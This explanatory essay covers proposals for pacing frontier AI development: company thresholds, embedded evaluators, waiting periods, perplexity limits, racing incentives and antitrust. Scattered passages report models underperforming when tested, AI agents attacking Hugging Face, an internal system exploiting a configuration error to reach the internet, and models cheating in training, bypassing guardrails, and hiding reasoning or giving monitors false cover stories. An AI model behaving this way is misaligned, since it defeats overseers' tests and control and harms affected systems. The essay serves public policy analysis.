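OpenAI's idea is to let developers past each threshold once they have shown sufficient safeguards. This builds on policies that the largest companies already have. Under these policies, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities during or after training. If the model has reached a threshold, or the tests can't rule it out, the developer adds the required safeguards or holds the model back.

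### Thresholds in company policies

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. Level 3 required filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports, and weakened an earlier pledge to pause.

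The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated "High" in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model is rated "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions.

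Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

The faster models improve between tests, the earlier the alert has to come. If a model's time horizon doubles every 131 days and the company tests every 90 days, the horizon grows about 1.6 times from one test to the next. A model at 62% of the dangerous level could reach that level by the next test, so the alert has to come at 62% or lower. Tests may give no warning of abilities that appear suddenly.

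The companies choose the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results themselves, and they can rewrite the policy. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform. When testers can't rule out a dangerous capability, it is sensible to treat the threshold as crossed, but this doesn't help if the model underperforms so convincingly that the test seems to rule the capability out. Testers can make such underperformance harder by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task before measuring its ability.

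### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used its High safeguards for cybersecurity in February 2026, on a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March as the first general-purpose model to have them (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra would reach the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

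OpenAI made the public version of Astra refuse advanced cybersecurity requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. A bank's security engineer who asks Astra to attack the bank's payment system to find its weak points gets the same refusal as a criminal would, unless OpenAI has approved her.

Astra crossed the highest threshold in OpenAI's policy, which changed who could use which of its abilities but did not keep it off the market. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to withdraw Astra from public use if it couldn't guarantee the model's safety and monitor it effectively. A defender of the release could reply that the public never had access to the abilities that led to Astra's Critical rating.

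That reply covers misuse by customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, mostly running on an unreleased model. For such cases, the safeguards that matter are those a company uses during development, the stage outsiders can see least.

### Evaluators inside the companies

As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access that does not depend on any particular event. According to NDTV Profit, evaluators could enter the company's offices, use its systems and read its internal risk assessments. They would investigate incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. They could publish what they found, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

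Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow "at least some form" of embedded evaluators.

Lasting access lets evaluators follow a problem over time. An evaluator who gets a finished model for a week can see how it answers, but one who works alongside the development team can also ask why the team dropped a failing test and check two months later whether anyone fixed the fault. She can also read records of the model's everyday work, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested.

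Under a voluntary arrangement, though, evaluators can publish criticism but can't stop anything. Congressman Ted Lieu welcomed Anthropic's offer in September but told Amodei that it would have "limited effect if you can't control your models", The Tribune reports. He asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Another congressman, Ro Khanna, wanted a ban on self-improving AI, civil liability and criminal penalties.

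The company can also limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did by redacting key evidence in METR's November report. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of a security weakness would help attackers. A law could let evaluators give the unredacted version to a regulator, who could then act on it.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles, one of which would require embedded evaluators. The details in the table come from his text and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

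| Principle | When it applies | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally | The company assesses alignment, monitoring and security risks, and later discloses serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | To frontier models generally | Government agencies, or third parties they license, run compulsory tests |
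| Embedded evaluators | Continuously | Evaluators judge whether safety controls are adequate and work as the company describes |
| Speed limit | When a new model has significantly greater capabilities | The company waits 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve the capabilities of later ones |
| Pacing | When a model passes certain capability thresholds | Safety and security improve to match, or the law can stop training or deployment |

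Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for models on the market. In June, its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that developers test their models for four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results. The November outline extends this requirement to training and internal use, so it would have covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

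If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, its training or its internal use. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure so that they don't make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026) supports this power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He expects officials to still face disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature, but he would rather trust them than the companies.

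An earlier draft bill from Anthropic shows what one such procedure might look like. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only when a model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An independent evaluator, whom the company might pay, would have 72 hours to report the danger to the Department of Commerce. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the release, and no other agency could order a halt.

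Under those terms, an evaluator who expected a model to help criminals steal $200 million would have no grounds to trigger the process. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that the bill would override state laws without setting a strong federal standard. He quotes a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the company was still working out whether and how to put newer ideas about pacing into law.

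Amodei's November position is stricter on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies would stay liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a stronger proposal, a bill from Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

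People who agree that progress should slow disagree about what should set the pace. Lifland would rather cap the computing power a company may use for AI research than rely on a threshold system. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but thresholds require someone to judge whether a safety case is convincing, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei considers limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI easier to evade than assessments of how a model behaves.

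Both worries are reasonable. A company under a cap could record research runs as customer traffic, or find ways to get more research out of each chip. A company under a threshold system could choose tests that its model was likely to pass. Access to internal records would make it much easier for evaluators to catch false entries, but they would still have to judge whether a safety case was sound. If evaluators are much better at checking records than at judging safety cases, that is a reason to prefer Lifland's cap, at least for now.

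### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Amodei's speed limit is meant for the stage between today's use of AI in research and what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A qualified agency could substantially extend the initial wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the speed limit to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away.

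According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is an experiment and does not apply to research on safety, security and alignment.

Häggström's total of 84 days for six generations assumes that all research stops during each wait. On the same assumption, 90-day waits would add 540 days. The true delay is smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new one would make research 1.5 times as fast, then in 60 days with the old model they do as much as they would have done in 40 days with the new one. They lose 20 days, not 60. In general:

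time lost per generation = wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here, s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The formula assumes that the wait is shorter than the time each generation takes to develop.

| Wait | Six full waits | Time lost over six generations, s = 1.5 | Time lost over six generations, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | 56 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 240 days |
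| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | 360 days |

More detailed modelling also gives delays of months at most. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. In that model, a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day period by 37 days. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he hopes for.

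Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For 14-day waits, he estimates delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both analyses depend on the same project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other.

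The case for the control rod is stronger if self-improvement becomes very fast. With a 60-day wait, all the research that AI does in any 60-day period relies on models that existed before the period began. Improvements made during that period can't speed up further improvements until the next period. This rules out the endless series of ever-shorter doublings described earlier, however productive the models are. Progress could still be very fast, but people would have a fixed interval to notice it.

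That interval also gives evaluators time to test the model. If they discover on day 40 that it quietly inserts flaws into code, the model will not yet have written any of the code that trains its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have ended almost four weeks before that discovery.

### Making a waiting period enforceable

A rule of this kind must define when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a detailed definition. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it may want to use, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The developer may then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90, since some problems, such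 as those involving swarms of agents, take longer to find.

The design also accounts for gradual improvement by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains add up until they count as substantial. If it compared each checkpoint only with the one before, a developer could make ten small improvements and never trigger a wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, which the proposal doesn't specify. In an emergency, the auditor could release a checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

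Training would continue during the wait. Annawang chose this partly because a ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during a ban, so the next model might make a larger jump. But if training continues, a successor could be nearly finished by the time testers find a problem with its predecessor.

Anthropic's voluntary rule has no such mechanisms. TechTrenches objects that outsiders can't tell whether the company follows it, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The boundary of safety work is unclear, because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning helps researchers monitor the model, but they can also use it to train the next one to reason better. Embedded evaluators could at least read the records and challenge doubtful cases. Lifland sees some value in the experiment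 as practice for longer waits.

### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit before they reach it, based partly on a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts held-out data. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that developers would commit not to cross the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. After meeting the milestone, developers could proceed to the next limit.

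Pachocki thinks the need is urgent because AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. He also expects today's methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as models get better at telling when developers are testing or training them.

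An advantage of perplexity is that a company could watch its model's score fall during training and stop before it reached a limit developers had agreed on, such as a log-perplexity of 0.72. A base model also has little opportunity to underperform deliberately on the test, because training continually pushes it to predict as well as it can.

But a limit would give companies a reason to make their models look less capable. A developer near 0.72 could leave some code out of pretraining, score worse on OpenAI's code, and teach the model to program afterwards. It could also stop at 0.73 and focus on post-training, which perplexity doesn't capture. OpenAI concedes that new methods can blur the boundary between training stages.

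The other measurements that Pachocki wants to use could help here. A combined rule might require a stop at 0.72 or when the model's time horizon reaches a month, whichever comes first. A company that shifted its effort to post-training would then reach the second limit. But time horizons depend on tests that a finished model may recognise, so the combined rule loses part of the advantage of using perplexity.

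The numbers in these examples are invented because OpenAI has not proposed any. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times reports that Reuters found he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without a verifier, a company could declare that its new monitor was good enough and continue development. Pachocki does want common standards for testing models before their first use and for having people look for flaws in the safety cases. Such standards would let outsiders challenge a company's declaration if the company published enough of the evidence.

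### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which would rise with human capabilities and with confidence in safety. OpenAI wants common standards that allow for different technical approaches and that all developers apply consistently, and it accepts that interpreting them will take judgement. It doesn't give a number for the limit or say who would enforce it.

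Such a limit needs a scale that measures both people and machines. Perplexity isn't suitable, because people don't use their intelligence to predict the next piece of code. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose profiles that compare systems with adults, but only by the share of people each system outperforms. Once a system outperforms everyone, its score stays at 100% however much it improves, so the profiles can't measure progress in the range OpenAI wants to limit.

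It is also unclear whether testers would let people use AI tools when measuring their capabilities. If so, each new model would make people more capable and so raise the limit for the next one. Without AI tools, the limit would hardly move for decades unless confidence in safety alone raised it. Altman told followers on X that "the details will matter a lot", Gupta reports.

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by testing whether people can still oversee a system, which is close to the monitorability that OpenAI wants to require at its first threshold. Testers could plant errors in a model's plans and see how many a team of experts finds with the best monitoring tools. If the team found 95% of the errors in one model's plans but only 60% in its successor's, the successor would be past the limit until the tools improved. The test could still overstate how well people can oversee the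 model, because planted errors might be easier to find than flaws a capable model had tried to hide.

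## Can companies slow down while they compete?

OpenAI wants all developers to follow the same safety standards, so that more careful companies don't fall behind their rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own. Whether they are right depends on what a company gains by racing, how dangerous it thinks racing is, and how much it knows about its rivals.

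### A race between two companies

Suppose two equally good AI companies, Alder and Birch, share a market worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both companies, so we subtract the expected harm from both scores, no matter which one races.

If the danger is small, each company loses 1 point when only one of them races and 2 when both do. If the danger is large, each loses 4 points when only one races and 5 when both do. Each cell below gives Alder's score and then Birch's.

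| Choices | Small danger | Large danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Alder slows, Birch races | 1, 7 | −2, 4 |
| Alder races, Birch slows | 7, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

When the danger is small, Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if Birch slows, and 3 instead of 1 if Birch races. Birch is in the same position, so both race and get 3, though each would get 5 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

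When the danger is large, Alder does best by copying Birch. If Birch slows, Alder gets 5 points by slowing and 4 by racing. If Birch races, that alone creates most of the danger, and Alder gets −2 by slowing and 0 by racing. Alder's choice depends on what it expects Birch to do. If it thinks Birch is 50% likely to slow, slowing is worth 1.5 points on average and racing is worth 2. At 90%, slowing is worth 4.3 and racing 3.6. Slowing is the better choice only when the chance is above two thirds, so an inspector who could prove that Birch had slowed might be enough to persuade Alder to slow too.

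When the danger is small, an inspector isn't enough, because Alder would race even if it knew Birch had slowed. A 3-point fine for racing would change that. Alder would then get 4 points by racing if Birch slowed and 0 if Birch raced, and in both cases it would do better by slowing.

Inspection can also work without a fine if the companies choose again every month. Alder gains 2 points a month by secretly racing, but once Birch notices and races too, Alder gets 2 points a month less than if both had stayed slow. Alder therefore comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than half of the time left. The threat of Birch racing too is weakest near the end, when Alder might expect to win before Birch can respond.

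Some people think a company should slow down whatever its rivals do. The table would support them if two companies racing were far more dangerous than one. If the penalty when both race were 8 points instead of 5, Alder would get −3 by racing while Birch races and −2 by slowing down. Olle Häggström's case for stopping unilaterally holds only if something like this is true or if the company cares about more than its own score.

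Real companies seem to lack the information that an inspector would provide. OpenAI says it increasingly makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Embedded evaluators at every company could make a big difference if the companies' leaders believe the danger is as large as they say. Leaders who privately think it is small will probably keep racing until a law penalizes them for it.

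The market might also reward caution more than the table assumes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He has a good point about products, but customers have much less influence over a model that a company uses only for its own research, like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

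Amodei relies on competition for staff as well as customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". The strategy works best for the leading company, and he concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

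### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed other development after the Hugging Face incident in July, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now holds models back when it needs more time, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

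Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would erase almost half its lead. Models' time horizons grow by about 25% in six weeks at METR's 131-day doubling time. The loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through post-training.

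In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Alder would also keep developing in the large-danger case if it expected Birch to race. Anthropic's later delay shows that it will sometimes slow down without a promise, but rivals can't plan around a delay they learn about afterwards.

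Both companies have also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about eight weeks after its pause ended. Neither launch breaks a promise, because pacing never meant halting releases, but the pauses have been short enough to fit between product launches. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic also decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

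Outsiders can check the release dates and the wording of published policies, and independent investigators have examined the Hugging Face incident. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced are harder to verify, because no outside body appears to have published records of which training runs stopped or whether the same chips went to other research. METR's researchers inside Anthropic may be able to check the six-week delay.

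### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

On 24 November, Axios published an investigation based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

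The sources gave two main reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to get high scores in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. The most advanced models had also hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra found no reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, but the sources were describing stronger models that outsiders can't test.

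Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. A third group would keep the strongest models inside the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* explains that customers might then use them only through limited products, such as ones for science or mathematics.

All the sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But neither company disputed the central claim in its reply. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. As of 24 November, neither company had announced that it would stop releasing its models, according to Infobae.

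A company can withhold a model without slowing down. If Alder keeps its best model private and uses it to design the next one, it may be advancing as fast as ever while its rivals and the public see only an older product. Release dates would then be a poor guide to the pace of development, and evaluators would need access to a company's internal work to judge that pace.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

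OpenAI made a more drastic commitment in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. The companies would agree on the details case by case, but the commitment would typically take effect once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The rival could then slow down because OpenAI would no longer be trying to overtake it.

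OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked this promise or formally withdrawn it, and its 30 November statement doesn't mention it. In that statement, OpenAI says that developers must keep competing commercially and nationally while they work together on common standards, and that it wants many companies to succeed.

The promise would be hard to enforce even if OpenAI still stands by it, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. If it accepted Amodei's prediction that AI will surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything by January 2028, Anthropic might meet the two-year trigger, but OpenAI could reply that it is at least as close itself. OpenAI's Greg Brockman already thinks AGI has arrived, and the charter doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival that comes second.

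### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former White House AI adviser, answered the September calls for a slowdown by telling OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead". In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he argued that the two companies are the frontier, so they can slow it without waiting for new laws. He also thought a slowdown would serve their own interests, because customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge product-liability claims. He would conclude that their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture" if they refused to slow down until they got the rules they wanted.

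Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are meant to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article that supports Sacks, gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which it says approved no new major airline in 40 years. It argues that AI rules would similarly protect the leading companies, because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

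The article also questions who would do the auditing. Some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups, and Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A law could deal with this objection by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

The argument about costs is weaker when rules apply only to frontier models, since most start-ups would be exempt, but it still matters for newcomers trying to reach the frontier. The article's complaint that Amodei said nothing about product liability is now out of date, because his November outline would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. His proposed waiting period would also most affect the company with the most capable new model, which is often his own.

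The timing of Anthropic's share sale gave critics another reason to be suspicious. The company had already filed confidentially to sell shares when Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September. It went public in mid-November, in what The Business Times describes as the biggest initial offering in history, and his second essay followed two weeks later. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed the first essay to help the sale.

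It isn't obvious that such warnings would help. Investors may like to hear that a company's technology is extraordinarily powerful, but they have less reason to like delays or the "existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic listed in its prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning Axios published its investigation. They then rose more than 10% on the day of Amodei's second essay. The shares were already volatile, so neither change is strong evidence of how investors viewed the warnings.

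OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of caution. Neither statement includes a figure for the loss.

Employees' warnings are better evidence of sincerity. Almost 1,400 people at frontier companies signed the July letter asking for the tools to pace development. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with him. Townhall objects that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months and once held a scholarship from an investor's foundation. Neither fact explains why Hubinger agreed,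 or why so many current employees told Axios they feared their executives would put profit before safety.

Self-interest and sincere fear can coexist. An executive may believe that AI could kill millions of people and still prefer the safety rule that hurts her competitors most. A legislator can judge each proposed rule by whom it burdens and whether it reduces the danger, without deciding what Amodei really thinks.

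### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Companies that agree to slow down together might be at risk under US competition law, though a company that slows down on its own faces little risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and "naked" limits on output, as illegal whatever their effects. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

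The outcome of a case could therefore depend on how the court classified the pacing agreement. If Alder and Birch agreed only to develop new capabilities more slowly, the court might call it a naked limit on output, and their safety reasons probably wouldn't be an adequate defense. Their legal position would be stronger if they shared safety research and each set its own timetable.

Lawyers disagree about the cases in between. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful, Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

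Joint standards can also make products worse. According to Clubic, several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to cut them more than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could likewise agree on a safety test and then agree to do no more than pass it.

In September, Amodei asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

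Officials have been more open to narrow cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. A 2014 policy already reassures companies that they can share technical information about cyber threats, and officials could write similar guidance for AI incidents. That guidance might not cover an agreement about the pace of development, and it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that one lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress.

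The companies wouldn't need an agreement if Congress required all of them to wait. A law could also penalize racing, which is necessary when Alder and Birch would each rather race no matter what the other does.

### What the US government has done

Trump has refused to slow AI development because he thinks China would catch up. In TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*, he says that the US is ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that prefers to race would face no penalty. Companies that want to slow down if their rivals do could still find reassurance in an auditor's report.

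As of the end of November, Congress had not passed a law limiting the pace of AI development. Proposals ranged from Amodei's waiting period to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to punish developing superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. In response to the Axios investigation, Senator Brian Schatz said that waiting until the next year was "absolutely indefensible".

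Lawmakers were closer to agreeing on export controls. They were negotiating to add three bills to defence legislation that must pass by the end of 2026. The bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three.

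Export controls on chips could give American companies more time to slow down. Suppose they are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals and pause development for six. If the Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to two months. If a shortage of chips cuts their speed by a third, they make four months' progress during the pause, leaving a lead of four months. The controls could also make cooperation harder, because Beijing has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back.

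### Could the US and China slow down together?

China's government dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the US and the world. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, so his plan may look to Beijing like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

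Chinese officials have their own worries about AI. White reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party, partly because of cyberattacks. A government that fears AI might accept limits for its own protection, even if it distrusts the Americans who propose them.

After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI. If an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it was not behind the attack. But neither government could use it to check whether the other had slowed its AI training.

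Amodei's plan would need ways to verify compliance, including international inspections. Holland & Knight considers this the most distant and speculative part of his proposal. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. He compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which rival countries eventually began to discuss limits because the consequences had become so serious.
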